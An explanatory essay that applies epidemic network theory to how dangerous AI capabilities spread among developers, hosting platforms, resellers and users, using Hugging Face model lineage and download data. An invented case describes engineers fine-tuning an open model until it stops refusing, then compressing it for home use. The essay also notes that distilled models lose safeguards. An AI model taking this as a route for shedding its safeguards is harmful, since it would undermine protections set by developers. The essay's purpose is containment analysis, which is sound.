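# Limiting the spread of dangerous AI capabilities through networks of developers and users

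## What spreads when an AI capability spreads, and between whom?

In AI policy, a dangerous capability is something an AI system can do, or help a person do, that could cause severe harm, such as finding and exploiting software flaws or helping someone make a biological weapon. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, are usually the first to build systems with such capabilities. Other developers then catch up, businesses build the systems into products, and some versions end up on individuals' own computers. Researchers call this process diffusion.

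Much of the spread of AI capabilities does good. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), so smaller laboratories and poorer countries depend on what others share. But harmful capabilities spread through the same channels. One family of proposals for dealing with this is based on who passes models to whom, which participants have the most connections, and which connections join groups that otherwise have little contact. Epidemiologists study disease in a similar way, and some of their methods might work for AI too, though that depends a good deal on what exactly is spreading.

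### What carries a capability

Lists of dangerous capabilities are similar but not identical. The one in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear knowledge, psychological manipulation, AI research, and enough autonomy to raise the risk that people lose control of a system.

A capability spreads when people copy the things that carry it. The most complete carrier is a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. Code also carries capabilities, including the programs for training a model and those that let a finished model use tools or work through a long task. A published paper carries less, because the reader still has to put the method into practice. A model's outputs are a carrier because another developer can train a model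 on them. Prompts that get a model to do what its developer meant it to refuse can be shared as easily as any other text. The rest is know-how, which people often never write down.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) proposes one set of protections for model weights and another for algorithmic insights. This separation seems right, because securing the weights does not stop the spread of a method that has already been published.

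### The participants and their links

An original developer trains a model from scratch. A modifier changes somebody else's model by training it further, compressing it, merging it with another, or adding a component; the result is a derivative model. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) observes that modifiers can raise the risk, even unintentionally, by making a model more capable or by weakening its safeguards. A hosting platform, such as Hugging Face, lets developers post models for others to download. A deployer puts a model into a product or service, a reseller sells access it buys elsewhere, and a user is whoever finally applies the model to a task.

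One organisation can fill several of these roles. OpenAI, for example, is a research laboratory, a supplier of models to other firms and the operator of a chatbot. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026), which gives this example, represents the industry as a directed network in which each organisation is a node and each link runs from a supplier to a recipient. Some links run back up the chain, as when data from users helps developers improve the models they supply. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) instead uses models and datasets as the nodes, which is useful for tracing what a derivative was built from.

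In a network for studying how capabilities spread, the useful nodes are the participants, and a link is a channel through which a capability can pass between two of them. Cen and colleagues also include investments, partnerships and competition as links in their map. They map only organisations, whereas the network here also includes individuals, such as a hobbyist at home or an engineer changing jobs.

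In such a network, a hub is a node with far more links than most, such as a large hosting platform. A long-range link joins groups that otherwise have little contact. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI does not offer direct access to its models in China, Russia or Iran. A reseller with customers in those countries is therefore a long-range link, as is an engineer who leaves a laboratory in one country for a laboratory in another.

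### The routes from one holder to the next

How much spreads depends first on the developer. Some models stay private. Hosted models run on the provider's computers, and customers use them over the internet through a chatbot or a programming interface (API) that lets their own software send requests. The provider can watch what customers do and cut them off. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model.

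Publishing a model's weights is the simplest way to spread its capabilities. The recipient gets the whole model and needs only a machine to run it on and the skill to set it up. Part of the attraction is privacy. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, to analyse an attack on itself. It ran the model on its own machines, so none of the attacker's data had to leave its systems. Criminals who run a model themselves get the same privacy. Tse, Galeev and colleagues, who work for the safety organisation Concordia AI and for Z.AI, the developer of the GLM models, concede in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) that after release a developer can neither observe misuse nor trace it to a source. The developer also cannot take the model back. A platform can delete the model's page, which Bengio and colleagues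 think puts off many casual users, but anyone who kept the file can post it elsewhere.

Theft and leaks give other people the same file without the developer's consent. In 2023 Meta offered its Llama model to researchers on request, and somebody leaked it online within a week (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*). Outright theft is harder to document, and Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025. Someone who obtains a model in either way must supply much the same things as someone who downloads an open model, but may not have the instructions. Recovery is conceivable in these cases, unlike after publication. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) allows that the authorities might stop the weights from spreading further if only a few people have them. However, it would be extremely difficult to prove that nobody had made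 another copy. Even a developer that wanted to destroy its own model could hardly prove it had done so, because ordinary training puts copies on many chips and saves many intermediate versions.

Distillation can spread a capability without anyone copying the original model's weights. A developer sends a strong model many questions, collects the answers and trains a weaker model on them. Companies routinely do this with their own models to get smaller, cheaper versions, but in February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of doing it to its Claude models without permission. The developer needs a model to start from, chips, engineers and well-chosen questions, and ends up with a new model that has its own weights. The provider of the original model can close the developer's account but cannot recall answers it has already sent. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation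 attacks* (2026) warns that models built this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. Anthropic has a commercial interest in making this claim, but it is plausible because a model trained on answers about programming would see few examples of the original refusing a request.

Independent rebuilding requires the most from the recipient, who starts with a paper, or sometimes only with the news that something works. The best history of it is Ben Cottier's 2022 study for Rethink Priorities, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, which follows GPT-3, OpenAI's language model described in May 2020, and eight similar models. Cottier distinguished between open publication, replication (training a near-identical model from scratch), incremental research (changing an existing method slightly and getting something as good or better) and multiple discovery (two groups reaching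 the same idea independently). Meta set out to replicate GPT-3 and took 23 months to succeed. Its model, OPT-175B, scored about 2% lower on average. Computing power was the main obstacle, followed by expertise. Data and ideas were much smaller obstacles, because data was cheap by comparison and most of the ideas were public.

Training costs still fell quickly. Cottier estimated that the final training run cost about $12 million for GPT-3 and about $1.7 million for OPT-175B, though the GPT-3 figure is very uncertain. Better chips explain part of the drop, as do published methods and free software. Cottier used the term "diffusion cascade" for the way the spread of tools, datasets and smaller models speeds up the spread of the model itself.

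DeepMind took only seven months to produce a better model than GPT-3. According to Cottier, it already had the chips, data and engineers, but had not realised that such a model would be worth building. The announcement of GPT-3 gave a rival that strong most of what it needed, and no one can withdraw an announcement. A rebuilt model is a substitute, meaning another route to much the same capability, so someone the first developer turns away can go to the second.

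Intermediated access is at the other extreme, since the recipient pays to use a model but holds no copy of it. Zhang and colleagues studied what they call shadow APIs, services that resell access to hosted models without saying how they obtain it, often in places where the provider does not sell. They found 17 of these services in the code behind 187 academic papers. Of 24 connections they tested at three of the services, 11 failed a check of which model was answering. Accuracy on a set of medical questions fell from 84% with Google's own Gemini 2.5 Flash to about 37% with the resold versions. The original provider can in principle end this kind of access at once by closing the reseller's account, though Anthropic reports that a new account soon replaces each one it bans. A laboratory that buys enough answers through a reseller can also use them to train its own model, a process called distillation,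 after which it no longer needs the reseller or the provider.

Capabilities also spread when staff change employers. Staff bring judgement about what to try, what usually goes wrong and how to fix it, which their former employer cannot take back. The new employer still has to supply chips, data and colleagues. Rethink Priorities estimated that a team building a model like GPT-3 needed at least two years of combined experience with models of that scale, which a couple of good hires could supply. Bernardi and colleagues argue that stolen documents are often of limited use without someone who knows what they leave out, so a government might try to reduce the incentive for such people to work for the thief.

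### One model's journey, from laboratory to home computer

An invented case makes the sequence easier to follow. Call the developer Alder and its model Heron.

1. Alder trains Heron on 20,000 chips. Heron has 600 billion weights, which at two bytes each fill 1.2 terabytes. It is very good at finding flaws in software, and Alder has trained it to refuse requests to attack other people's systems.
2. Alder posts the weights on a hosting platform.
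3. A team of professional engineers downloads Heron, trains it further until it stops refusing, and posts the result. This is a safety-removed model, a derivative that no longer turns down harmful requests.
4. Somebody else compresses the safety-removed version. They use its answers to train a small model of 30 billion weights, which takes up 60 gigabytes, and then store each weight in half a byte instead of two, which brings the file down to 15 gigabytes.
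5. A hobbyist downloads the small file in about twenty minutes over an ordinary home connection and runs it on a gaming computer, offline.

Step 4 uses two kinds of compression, quantization and distillation. Quantization stores the same model's weights less precisely, which changes the model slightly. *LLM distillation*, a handbook page from the software company Modular, explains that distillation makes an entirely new model. The sizes are realistic, since researchers have distilled DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights, into models as small as 1.5 billion. The small Heron will be worse than the original, but only a test could show how much worse it is at finding software flaws.

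Alder took no part in steps 3 to 5 and may never hear of them. The hobbyist did nothing difficult. Tse and colleagues sort the people who might misuse an open model into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and actors with resources like those of a developer. They worry most about how these groups interact, because one capable team can strip the safeguards and share the result with everyone less capable. If Alder had kept Heron as a hosted model, the chain would have had to begin with someone stealing Heron or distilling it from its answers.

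### Having a copy and being able to use it

The hobbyist in step 5 has a copy, but effective access also requires the computing power, skill and materials to use the capability. A framework from Bernardi and colleagues helps to distinguish having a copy from having effective access. It divides the path to harm into development, when someone creates a capability; diffusion, when it becomes available to various users; use; initial harm; and wider impact. In their example, a criminal uses a model to write deceptive emails, gets into an arms manufacturer's systems, and sells what is there to a foreign state. All the routes described above belong to diffusion. A person who has the file may go no further, because they lack the hardware or have no wish to do harm.

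In 2022 anyone could download BLOOM, an open-weight model about the size of GPT-3, but Rethink Priorities guessed that only hundreds to thousands of people had the resources and talent to run such a model themselves. Producing 150 million words with BLOOM took a day and about $240 of computing, plus about three months' work from a very good computer science graduate. OpenAI's customers could get the same number of words from its hosted GPT-3 for about $4,000, with almost no skill and without having a copy of the model.

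The skill barrier has since dropped for small models, because ordinary users can rely on ready-made software. It remains for the largest models, and Tse and colleagues think the danger from those lies mainly with well-resourced groups. Hardware is a smaller barrier than the cost of training might suggest. A model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a cluster of a few, according to Barnett, and the weights of the top open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a single disk.

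The gap between having a model and having a dangerous capability is wider when the capability requires physical materials. Breaking into computer networks takes little besides a computer and a connection, but making a pathogen takes a laboratory, ingredients and hands-on skill, none of which a model can supply, however good its advice. A hundred thousand copies of a model might therefore enable many new people to attack software but very few to build a biological weapon.

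Effective access can also grow without any copying, because hardware improves. The chips Meta used for OPT-175B were up to six times as efficient as those OpenAI had used for GPT-3 two years earlier. Such improvements help people run models as well as train them, so someone who has a model too large for their current computer may be able to run it on their next one.

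## How does the shape of a network decide how far something spreads?

The mathematics of spread on networks comes mostly from the study of disease. Epidemiologists wanted to know why some infections die out after a handful of cases while others reach most of a population. For a long time, their models assumed that people met at random. Around 2000, physicists began to model who has contact with whom. This made a large difference, especially where a few people have far more contacts than the rest.

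### Susceptible, infected, recovered

Epidemic models sort people into a few states. In the SI model, everyone is either susceptible or infected, and infected people stay infected permanently. In the SIS model, they recover and can catch the disease again, as with colds. In the SIR model, they either recover with lasting immunity, as with measles, or die, and in both cases they stop passing the disease on.

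*Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014), a review of the field, gives the basic results. Suppose an infected person infects others at a rate β and recovers at a rate μ, so the average infection lasts 1/μ. In a population with no cases yet, one case then causes an average of β/μ new cases, which is called the reproduction number, R0. If an infected person infects somebody every five days and stays infectious for ten, R0 is 2, and one case leads to two, then four, then eight. If R0 is 0.5, a hundred cases lead to fifty more, then twenty-five, and the outbreak ends after about two hundred cases in total.

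The epidemic threshold is the level of transmissibility at which R0 reaches 1. An outbreak dies out below this threshold and can grow large above it, though it may still die out if the first few people infected happen to recover before they infect anyone else. In the simplest version of these models, an outbreak that starts with one case dies out early about half the time when R0 is 2.

The threshold exists only because people recover. In the SI model nobody recovers, so the infection eventually reaches everyone connected to the first case by a chain of links, and the shape of the network affects only how soon. Of these models, SI is the closest to the spread of a published AI model file, since people keep their copy when they pass one on.

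### Why a few hubs matter so much

On a network, infection can pass only along links. Let λ be the infection rate along one link divided by the recovery rate. This is roughly the number of times an infected node would pass the infection along that link before recovering. If every node has k links, then R0 is k × λ, and the threshold, where R0 equals 1, is λ = 1/k. With four links per node, the threshold is 0.25.

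In most real networks, some nodes have many more links than others. *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* (2001), by the physicists Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, analysed four years of reports on 814 computer viruses. Most strains disappeared within two months, but the rest typically lasted about 14 months for some types and six to nine months for others, even though anti-virus software usually came out within days or weeks of the first report. Yet these surviving viruses infected only a tiny fraction of computers. In the standard model, that could happen only if every one of them had a λ just above the threshold, which would be a strange coincidence. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani suggested instead that the viruses were spreading by email through a network with very large hubs. In such a network the threshold is close to zero, so even a virus that spreads weakly can persist at a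 low level.

They wrote out the general formula the following year, in *Immunization of complex networks*:

threshold = ⟨k⟩ / ⟨k²⟩

Here ⟨k⟩ is the mean number of links per node, and ⟨k²⟩ is the mean of the squared number of links. The square appears because a node with ten times as many links as another has about ten times the chance of catching the infection early on, and then has ten times as many ways to pass it on.

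If 99% of a network's nodes have 3 links and 1% have 103, the mean is still 4, but the mean square is 0.99 × 9 + 0.01 × 10,609 = 115, compared with 16 when every node has 4 links. The threshold is the mean divided by the mean square, so it falls from 4/16 = 0.25 to 4/115, or about 0.035, and an infection one-seventh as transmissible can keep spreading. The hubs are only 1% of the nodes but have about 26% of all link ends, so a random link leads to a hub about a quarter of the time. A node reached by following a random link has 28.75 links on average, and the threshold is 1 divided by that average.

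Removing the hubs, for example by vaccinating them, leaves the other nodes with about 2.2 links on average and raises the threshold to about 0.40. This is higher than the threshold in the network where everyone has four links, because fewer links remain. Removing a random 1% of nodes would take out only one hub in a hundred and would hardly change the threshold.

| Network | Mean links | Mean squared links | Threshold |
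| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone has 4 links | 4 | 16 | 0.25 |
| 99% have 3 links, 1% have 103 | 4 | 115 | 0.035 |
| The same, without the hubs | 2.23 | 5.54 | 0.40 |
| The same, without a random 1% of nodes | 3.96 | 112.75 | 0.035 |

Hubs also speed up the spread, even in the SI model, which has no threshold. According to the review, the time an early outbreak takes to grow by a fixed factor is proportional to ⟨k⟩/(⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩). In the example, early growth is therefore about nine times as fast as in the network of equals. In computer simulations, the infection reaches the hubs first, then nodes with a moderate number of links, and finally the least connected nodes.

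The threshold formula depends on several assumptions. All nodes with the same number of links behave alike, and which nodes they link to is otherwise random. Every link transmits equally well, and in both directions. The network is very large and does not change in response to the outbreak. The formula also treats the states of neighbouring nodes as independent, although an infected node's neighbours are more likely than other nodes to be infected.

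Whether hubs prefer to link to other hubs makes little difference, at least in the extreme case where ⟨k²⟩ grows without limit as the network grows. Boguñá, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani proved in *Absence of epidemic threshold in scale-free networks with connectivity correlations* (2002) that the threshold still vanishes there. The independence assumption matters more in the SIS model. A large hub can infect its neighbours, recover, and catch the infection back from them, so together they can keep an infection alive on their own. The review reports proofs that in some very large networks this lets an infection persist at any λ, even where the formula gives a threshold above zero.

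The SIR model does not have this problem, because nobody catches the disease twice. Its threshold is slightly different, because a node cannot reinfect the neighbour that infected it. If T is the probability that an infected node infects a given neighbour before recovering, the critical value of T is ⟨k⟩/(⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩), which in the example is 4/111, or 0.036.

The assumption about direction matters here because many links in the AI industry run only one way. According to the review, the nodes that can start a large outbreak on a one-way network may be different from the ones it reaches. For example, a hobbyist who downloads models and shares nothing can be at the end of a long chain of copying but can't start one.

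### Networks with hubs of every size

Much of this research concerns scale-free networks, in which the fraction of nodes with k links is proportional to k^−γ (a power law). Very large hubs are rare in these networks, but not nearly as rare as in a bell curve. If the exponent γ is between 2 and 3, ⟨k²⟩ grows without limit as the network grows, so the formula's threshold falls towards zero. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani calculated in *Epidemic dynamics and endemic states in complex networks* (2001) that a threshold reappears when γ is above 3, because the largest hubs are then too rare to make ⟨k²⟩ grow without limit.

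Networks of this type can form when each new node is more likely to link to nodes that already have many links. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani simulated the SIS model on networks built this way, with up to 8.5 million nodes and three links per new node, and found no threshold. But an infection that spreads weakly stays rare. At λ = 0.05, their formula implies that only about 0.25% of nodes are infected at any one time.

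No real network is infinite, so the threshold never reaches zero. *Immunization of complex networks* estimates that a network of a million nodes grown by this rule has a threshold of about 0.05, compared with 0.17 for a network of the same density without hubs. The threshold shrinks slowly as the network grows, in proportion to one over the logarithm of the number of nodes. There may also be practical limits on the size of hubs. For example, a person has time to meet only so many people, although this doesn't restrict how many can download something from a website.

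### Which nodes to immunise

An immune node neither catches the infection nor passes it on. To stop an infection by immunising people at random, a health service has to cover a fraction 1 − (threshold/λ) of the population. For an infection with λ = 0.25 in the 99%/1% network, this is 86%. Immunising only the hubs, which are 1% of the population, would also stop it, because this raises the threshold to 0.40, above the infection's λ.

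Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani ran simulations with λ = 0.25 to compare immunising nodes at random with immunising the best-connected nodes, which they called targeted immunisation. On a network where nodes had similar numbers of links, random immunisation ended the infection once it covered about 38% of nodes, and targeting worked no better. On a scale-free network, random immunisation failed unless it covered nearly everyone, while targeting succeeded at about 16%. Their approximate formula gives 7% for the same case, less than half the coverage needed in the simulation. They also tested both approaches on a map of part of the Internet with 6,313 nodes. Immunising a random quarter of the nodes cut the infection by less than half, but targeting ended it at very low coverage. They admitted that nobody controlled the Internet centrally and that it was hard to see what organisation could carry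 out such a plan.

Targeting also requires a map of the network, which health services rarely have. *Efficient Immunization Strategies for Computer Networks and Populations* (Cohen, Havlin and ben-Avraham, 2003) proposes a method that doesn't need one. The acquaintance method is to choose people at random, ask each to name a random contact, and vaccinate that contact. It works because people with many contacts are more likely to be named.

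The 99%/1% network shows how well this can work. Only 1% of people are hubs, but a random contact is a hub about 26% of the time. If health workers ask a random 10% of people to name one contact each and vaccinate the people named, they reach about 8% of the population, including 92% of the hubs, without counting anyone's links. By Cohen and colleagues' equations, this raises the critical value of T in the SIR model from 0.036 to about 0.29. Vaccinating a random 8% would raise it only to 0.039.

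In the scale-free networks that Cohen and colleagues studied, their method cut the share of people who had to be immunized from nearly everyone to about 25%, even for an infection certain to pass along every link. They thought it would be harder to manipulate than asking people how many contacts they have, because it relies on what others report. It is still less efficient than targeting with a full map of the network. In *Improving immunization strategies* (2007), Gallos, Liljeros and colleagues proposed another method that uses only local information. It worked practically as well as targeting on three real social networks and a scale-free model.

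The best-connected nodes are not always the best ones to remove. A hub at the edge of a network may infect many neighbours who have few links of their own, so the infection goes no further. The review describes simulations of the SIR model on several real networks by Kitsak and colleagues, in which a node's position in the densely connected core predicted the size of an outbreak starting from that node much better than its number of links did. Another approach is to remove the nodes that lie on the most shortest paths between other nodes, which blocks the likeliest routes as well as many of the hubs. With enough information about the network, removing nodes that split it into pieces of roughly equal size may work better still. According to the review, this takes far fewer immunisations than targeting hubs. All these methods require more knowledge of the network than the acquaintance method.

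### How common are scale-free networks?

In the early 2000s many researchers believed that most large networks were scale-free. Broido and Clauset (2019), in *Scale-free networks are rare*, tested this on 928 data sets from biology, technology, transport, social life and information systems. For each they found the power law that best fitted the most connected nodes, checked whether it was statistically plausible, and compared it with four other distributions. Only 4% of the data sets met their strictest criteria, and 49% met none of their criteria. A log-normal distribution, which can also have a long tail of large values, fitted at least as well as a power law in 88% of cases. Social networks were at best weakly scale-free, but a few technological and biological networks met the strictest criteria.

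The claim annoyed a lot of people, including Albert-László Barabási, who had helped make scale-free networks famous in 1999. In *Love is All You Need*, Barabási (2018) replied, in part, that four well-known networks, among them the Internet's routers and an email network, look nothing like networks with purely random links. This is true, but Broido and Clauset had not argued that links form at random.

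A better objection concerns their method of classification. They turned each data set into one or more simple networks and, for several of their categories, asked whether at least half of these passed. In *Problems with classification, hypothesis testing, and estimator convergence*, van der Hoorn, Voitalov and colleagues (2020) imagined a universe in which exactly half of every network's possible outcomes pass. Every network in that universe is scale-free if the rule is "at least 50%", but none is if the rule is "more than 50%". Others thought the test too strict. *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019) applies a technique from the physics of phase transitions, and its results suggest that many real networks are scale-free but that their limited size obscures this. It also describes the argument of *Scale-free Networks Well Done* (2018), in which Voitalov and colleagues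 allowed poorly connected nodes to depart from the power law and concluded that scale-free networks are "definitely not rare".

Holme (2019), in *Rare and everywhere*, thought the two camps were partly talking about different things. One was interested in what a network would become if the same process kept growing it forever, and the other in the finite network that exists now. Strictly, the threshold can be zero only in an infinite network. Holme also thought most of his colleagues probably cared less about whether the tail follows a power law than about whether it is heavy, meaning that very large hubs are reasonably common.

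This seems the right view for containment. The nodes in the 99%/1% network have only two different numbers of links, so it isn't scale-free, yet a few hubs cut its threshold to a seventh. Someone planning to restrict hubs needs to know how unequal the numbers of links are, and can mostly ignore which curve fits them best. Ignoring the inequality is a more serious mistake because, according to *Epidemic processes in complex networks*, models that treat everyone as equally connected can put the threshold ten or more times too high.

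### Shortcuts between distant groups

A link can matter because of where it leads, even if neither end is a hub. In 1973 the sociologist Mark Granovetter argued in *The Strength of Weak Ties* that people often hear new things from acquaintances rather than close friends. Close friends tend to know one another and to have heard the same news, while acquaintances are more likely to belong to other circles, so links to them are more often long-range.

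In 1998 Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz measured how much difference such links make. They began with a ring of 1,000 nodes, each linked to its ten nearest neighbours. This network is highly clustered, meaning that a node's neighbours are usually linked to one another, and a typical pair of nodes is roughly 50 steps apart. They then moved one end of each link, with a small probability, to a random node. When they moved every link, a typical pair was only about three steps apart, but the clustering was gone.

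They found that moving a few links shortened the distance nearly that much and left the clustering almost intact. The first few shortcuts have a very large effect because each one connects two whole neighbourhoods and the neighbourhoods next to them. Real networks were similar. Among 225,226 film actors, linked if they had appeared in a film together, the average distance was 3.65 steps, although the actors were highly clustered.

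Watts and Strogatz also simulated a disease on these networks. When the disease was infectious enough to reach everybody, the time it took fell along with the distance between nodes, so a few shortcuts produced most of the speed-up. Shortcuts also made it easier for a less infectious disease to reach half the population. They help a disease spread because they lead to nodes it has not reached yet, whereas in a tight cluster many of an infected node's neighbours already have it.

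Shortcuts lower the threshold less than large hubs can. When Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani ran the SIS model on a fully rewired ring with an average of six links per node, the threshold was 0.164, close to the 1/6 that the simple formula gives for a network whose nodes all have six links. So random shortcuts can lower a clustered network's threshold to about that level, but lowering it much further takes nodes with far more links than average.

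The model suggests that cutting shortcuts may do little to slow spread. If a few shortcuts are enough to make a network small, it may stay small even after most of them are cut. Shortcuts are also hard to notice from inside the network, because the clustering around a typical node looks much the same whether or not there is a shortcut nearby. Members of a group may therefore not know how few links separate them from a distant group.

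### When one contact is not enough

In all of these models, a single contact can be enough to pass something on. Sociologists call this simple contagion, and it seems a reasonable description of downloading a file. But people may want to see several others use an expensive or unproven technology before they try it. Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, called this complex contagion. They found that as the number of contacts a person needs goes up, long ties, their term for long-range links, can impede diffusion instead of helping it.

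For example, suppose people are numbered around a ring, each linked to the two nearest people on either side, and everyone adopts a technology once two of their contacts have it. If persons 1 and 2 have the technology, person 3 adopts it because she is linked to both. Person 4 is linked to 2 and 3, so he adopts it next, and so on around the ring. Now suppose the link between 1 and 3 is replaced with a shortcut between 1 and 500. Person 500 has only one contact with the technology and doesn't adopt it. Persons 3 and 4 also have only one such contact, person 2, so the technology stops spreading in that direction.

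A wide bridge would help the technology spread between two groups, because its several links give people on the far side more than one contact with it. Random shortcuts seldom form such a bridge. In a ring of a thousand people, two shortcuts that start near each other have roughly a one in a thousand chance of ending at the same person. *Complex contagion* (2021), a set of Rutgers lecture slides, notes that it takes many random ties to make even one wide bridge, and that moving links to create those ties damages the local paths that complex contagion depends on.

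Close-knit groups form wide bridges more easily. *Complex contagions* (2022) offers this as a reason why many innovations, from farming equipment to Twitter memberships, have spread from one place to neighboring places, since people who live near one another usually have many contacts in common. Wide bridges can also span long distances, because large groups of peers on a site like Facebook can have many links to one another across continents. Two AI laboratories on different continents might have a wide bridge between them if a dozen of their engineers worked together in the past.

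These results depend on people keeping strictly to their thresholds. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (Eckles, Mossel and colleagues, 2018) modelled people who occasionally adopt after less contact than they would normally need. Shortcuts, or long ties, then usually sped up the spread instead of slowing it.

In the ring, person 500 has one contact with the technology and will usually ignore it. Occasionally, someone in that position tries it anyway, and occasionally one of their neighbours does too. That puts two adopters side by side in a part of the ring the technology had not reached, and it can then spread from there as usual in both directions. The same occasional exceptions get person 3 past the gap where a link is missing. With enough shortcuts, several of these new starting points appear, and they cover the ring much sooner than a single front moving one person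 at a time.

Eckles and colleagues proved results of this kind for idealised networks, then found similar results in simulations on real networks and under several other rules of adoption. They advise anyone who wants something to spread to encourage long ties rather than add links between people who already share a contact. This reply seems persuasive, because people surely do sometimes try a new technology on one recommendation. It suggests that long-range links matter to anyone trying to slow the spread, even of technologies that most people are reluctant to adopt. The exception would be a technology so costly or difficult that almost nobody adopts it after a single contact. In that case, a single link to a distant group may spread very little, and the places to watch are those where many links connect two groups.

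## What does the network of AI developers and users look like?

Nobody has mapped this whole network. Researchers know the Hugging Face part best, because the platform publishes who posted each public model, how many times people have downloaded it and, if the poster chose to say, which model it came from. Companies that sell access to hosted models publish much less about their customers, and copies on private computers leave no public record.

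### Family trees of models

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected the records of all 1.86 million models then public on Hugging Face and linked each model to any parent model listed in its record. Their map is larger than the "model atlas" of Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025), which drew on 1.1 million models. The links cover any way of making a derivative, including fine-tuning (further training). An original model and all its descendants form a family tree.

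The family tree of IBM's language model Granite 3.1, for example, included the original and 146 derivatives. Eighteen were made directly from the original, five by fine-tuning and thirteen by compression. Only two of those eighteen, both fine-tuned, had derivatives of their own, though the tree ran to five generations.

Some trees are wide and shallow, while others are long and thin. To compare them, Laufer and colleagues used structural virality, a measure from *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion* (Goel, Anderson and colleagues, 2016). Goel and colleagues wanted to distinguish Twitter posts that one account broadcast to a large audience from posts that people passed along to one another. Structural virality is the average number of steps between every pair of nodes in a tree. If one model has 146 children, most pairs are two steps apart, through the parent, and the structural virality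 is 1.99. If the same 147 models form a single chain, it is about 49. A tree in which one model has ten children, and each of those has ten more, has a structural virality of 3.6.

Laufer and colleagues found that many of the trees had quite low structural virality, meaning that most of the models in them came from one source, as in a broadcast. But there was also a lot of branching, and some lineages ran to nearly 40 generations.

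Their counts of fine-tuned models give a rough idea of how far broadcasting dominates. Of the 191,072 fine-tuning links they found, only 40,922 had a parent that was itself fine-tuned. About 79% of fine-tuned models therefore came directly from an original model, or at least from one that declared no fine-tuning parent. On average, a fine-tuned model had about 0.2 fine-tuned children. A disease with a reproduction number that far below 1 would soon die out.

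The families grow large anyway, because the originals reach so many developers directly. Laufer and colleagues counted nearly 120 million pairs of fine-tuned siblings, which implies that the average fine-tuned model shares its parent with about 1,250 others. These figures leave out compressed copies, added components and mergers, and the newest models had had little time to acquire children. The threshold formula for two-way networks would be misleading here, because a hub makes long chains of transmission more likely only if it receives as well as sends, and an original model has no parent to receive from.

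With an average of 0.2 children per model, a lineage of 40 generations is very unlikely to arise by chance, so a few lineages must be exceptional. This may be because some developers post each round of training as a separate model, in which case 40 generations might involve only a handful of people, or even one.

Laufer and colleagues also plotted the growth of the ten largest families. These grew slowly at first, then quickly, and then levelled off, an S-shaped curve that many innovations follow. The SI model of epidemics produces the same curve, because new infections slow as fewer people are left to infect. But the curve doesn't prove that the models spread from one developer to the next, since it could also appear if most developers took the original directly, some sooner than others, and then moved on to something newer. Hugging Face (2026), in *State of Open Source on Hugging Face: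 Spring 2026*, reported that interest in an open model tends to peak almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average, which fits developers taking the original directly better than it fits spread between developers.

### Licences and warnings along the way

A developer that publishes a model's weights can still set conditions on their use through a licence. Laufer and colleagues compared the licences of 320,065 pairs of parent and child models and found that about 15% of the pairs had different licences. They then arranged the 20 most common licences in the order that best fitted these changes. Commercial and restrictive licences were mostly at the start of the order and more permissive ones towards the end, and 84% of changes went from an earlier licence to a later one.

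The licence for Google's Gemma models came first in this order. It prohibits certain uses and requires anyone who passes on the model, or a derivative, to include a copy of the agreement. Developers of derivatives who switched to another licence most often chose Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain no such terms.

A new licence label doesn't necessarily free anyone from the original conditions, but a person who downloads a grandchild of Gemma may never see them. Laufer and colleagues suggest that the pressure towards openness is stronger than the fear of legal enforcement, though carelessness might explain as much of the change in licences. A parent's documentation was on average about twice as long as its child's, and about 30% of derivatives had documentation that included a phrase such as "automatically generated". A developer's warnings about dangerous uses could easily disappear in the same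 way as its licence terms.

### How unequal are the downloads?

Downloads are distributed very unequally across the network. According to Hugging Face's Spring report, the 200 most downloaded models, or 0.01% of the total, received 49.6% of all downloads. *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, covers the Summer report, which was published in August. It reports that 1.5% of repositories, the online folders in which people post models, received 99.2% of downloads. That is roughly 44,000 of the 2.96 million repositories that existed by then. Downloads are also concentrated among accounts, many of which post more than one model. *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* puts the share of the top 50 at about 80%.

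About half of models had fewer than 200 downloads according to Hugging Face's Spring report, but 85.6% did according to its Summer report. The number of repositories rose from 2.43 million to 2.96 million in the first seven months of the year. Even if nobody had downloaded any of the new ones, the share could hardly have gone above 60%, so Hugging Face must have counted differently the second time.

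The most downloaded models are also rarely the most capable. In July 2026 the most downloaded was all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that turns sentences into lists of numbers so that software can search text by meaning. Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* describes a snapshot in which it had 255.4 million downloads, 9.1% of the total for the top 3,000 models. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a machine-drafted summary of the Summer report, adds that none of the 25 most downloaded models was published in 2026 and 13 dated from 2022. Models with under a billion weights had 83% of all-time downloads, while those with over 100 billion had 1%.

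Restricting the most downloaded files would therefore do almost nothing about dangerous capabilities. The 1% matters more, and it understates how popular the leading large models are. Small models get most of the downloads partly because there are so many of them. Hugging Face cites a comparison of the ten most popular models in each size class, in which the median model with one to nine billion weights had only about four times as many downloads as the median model with over 100 billion.

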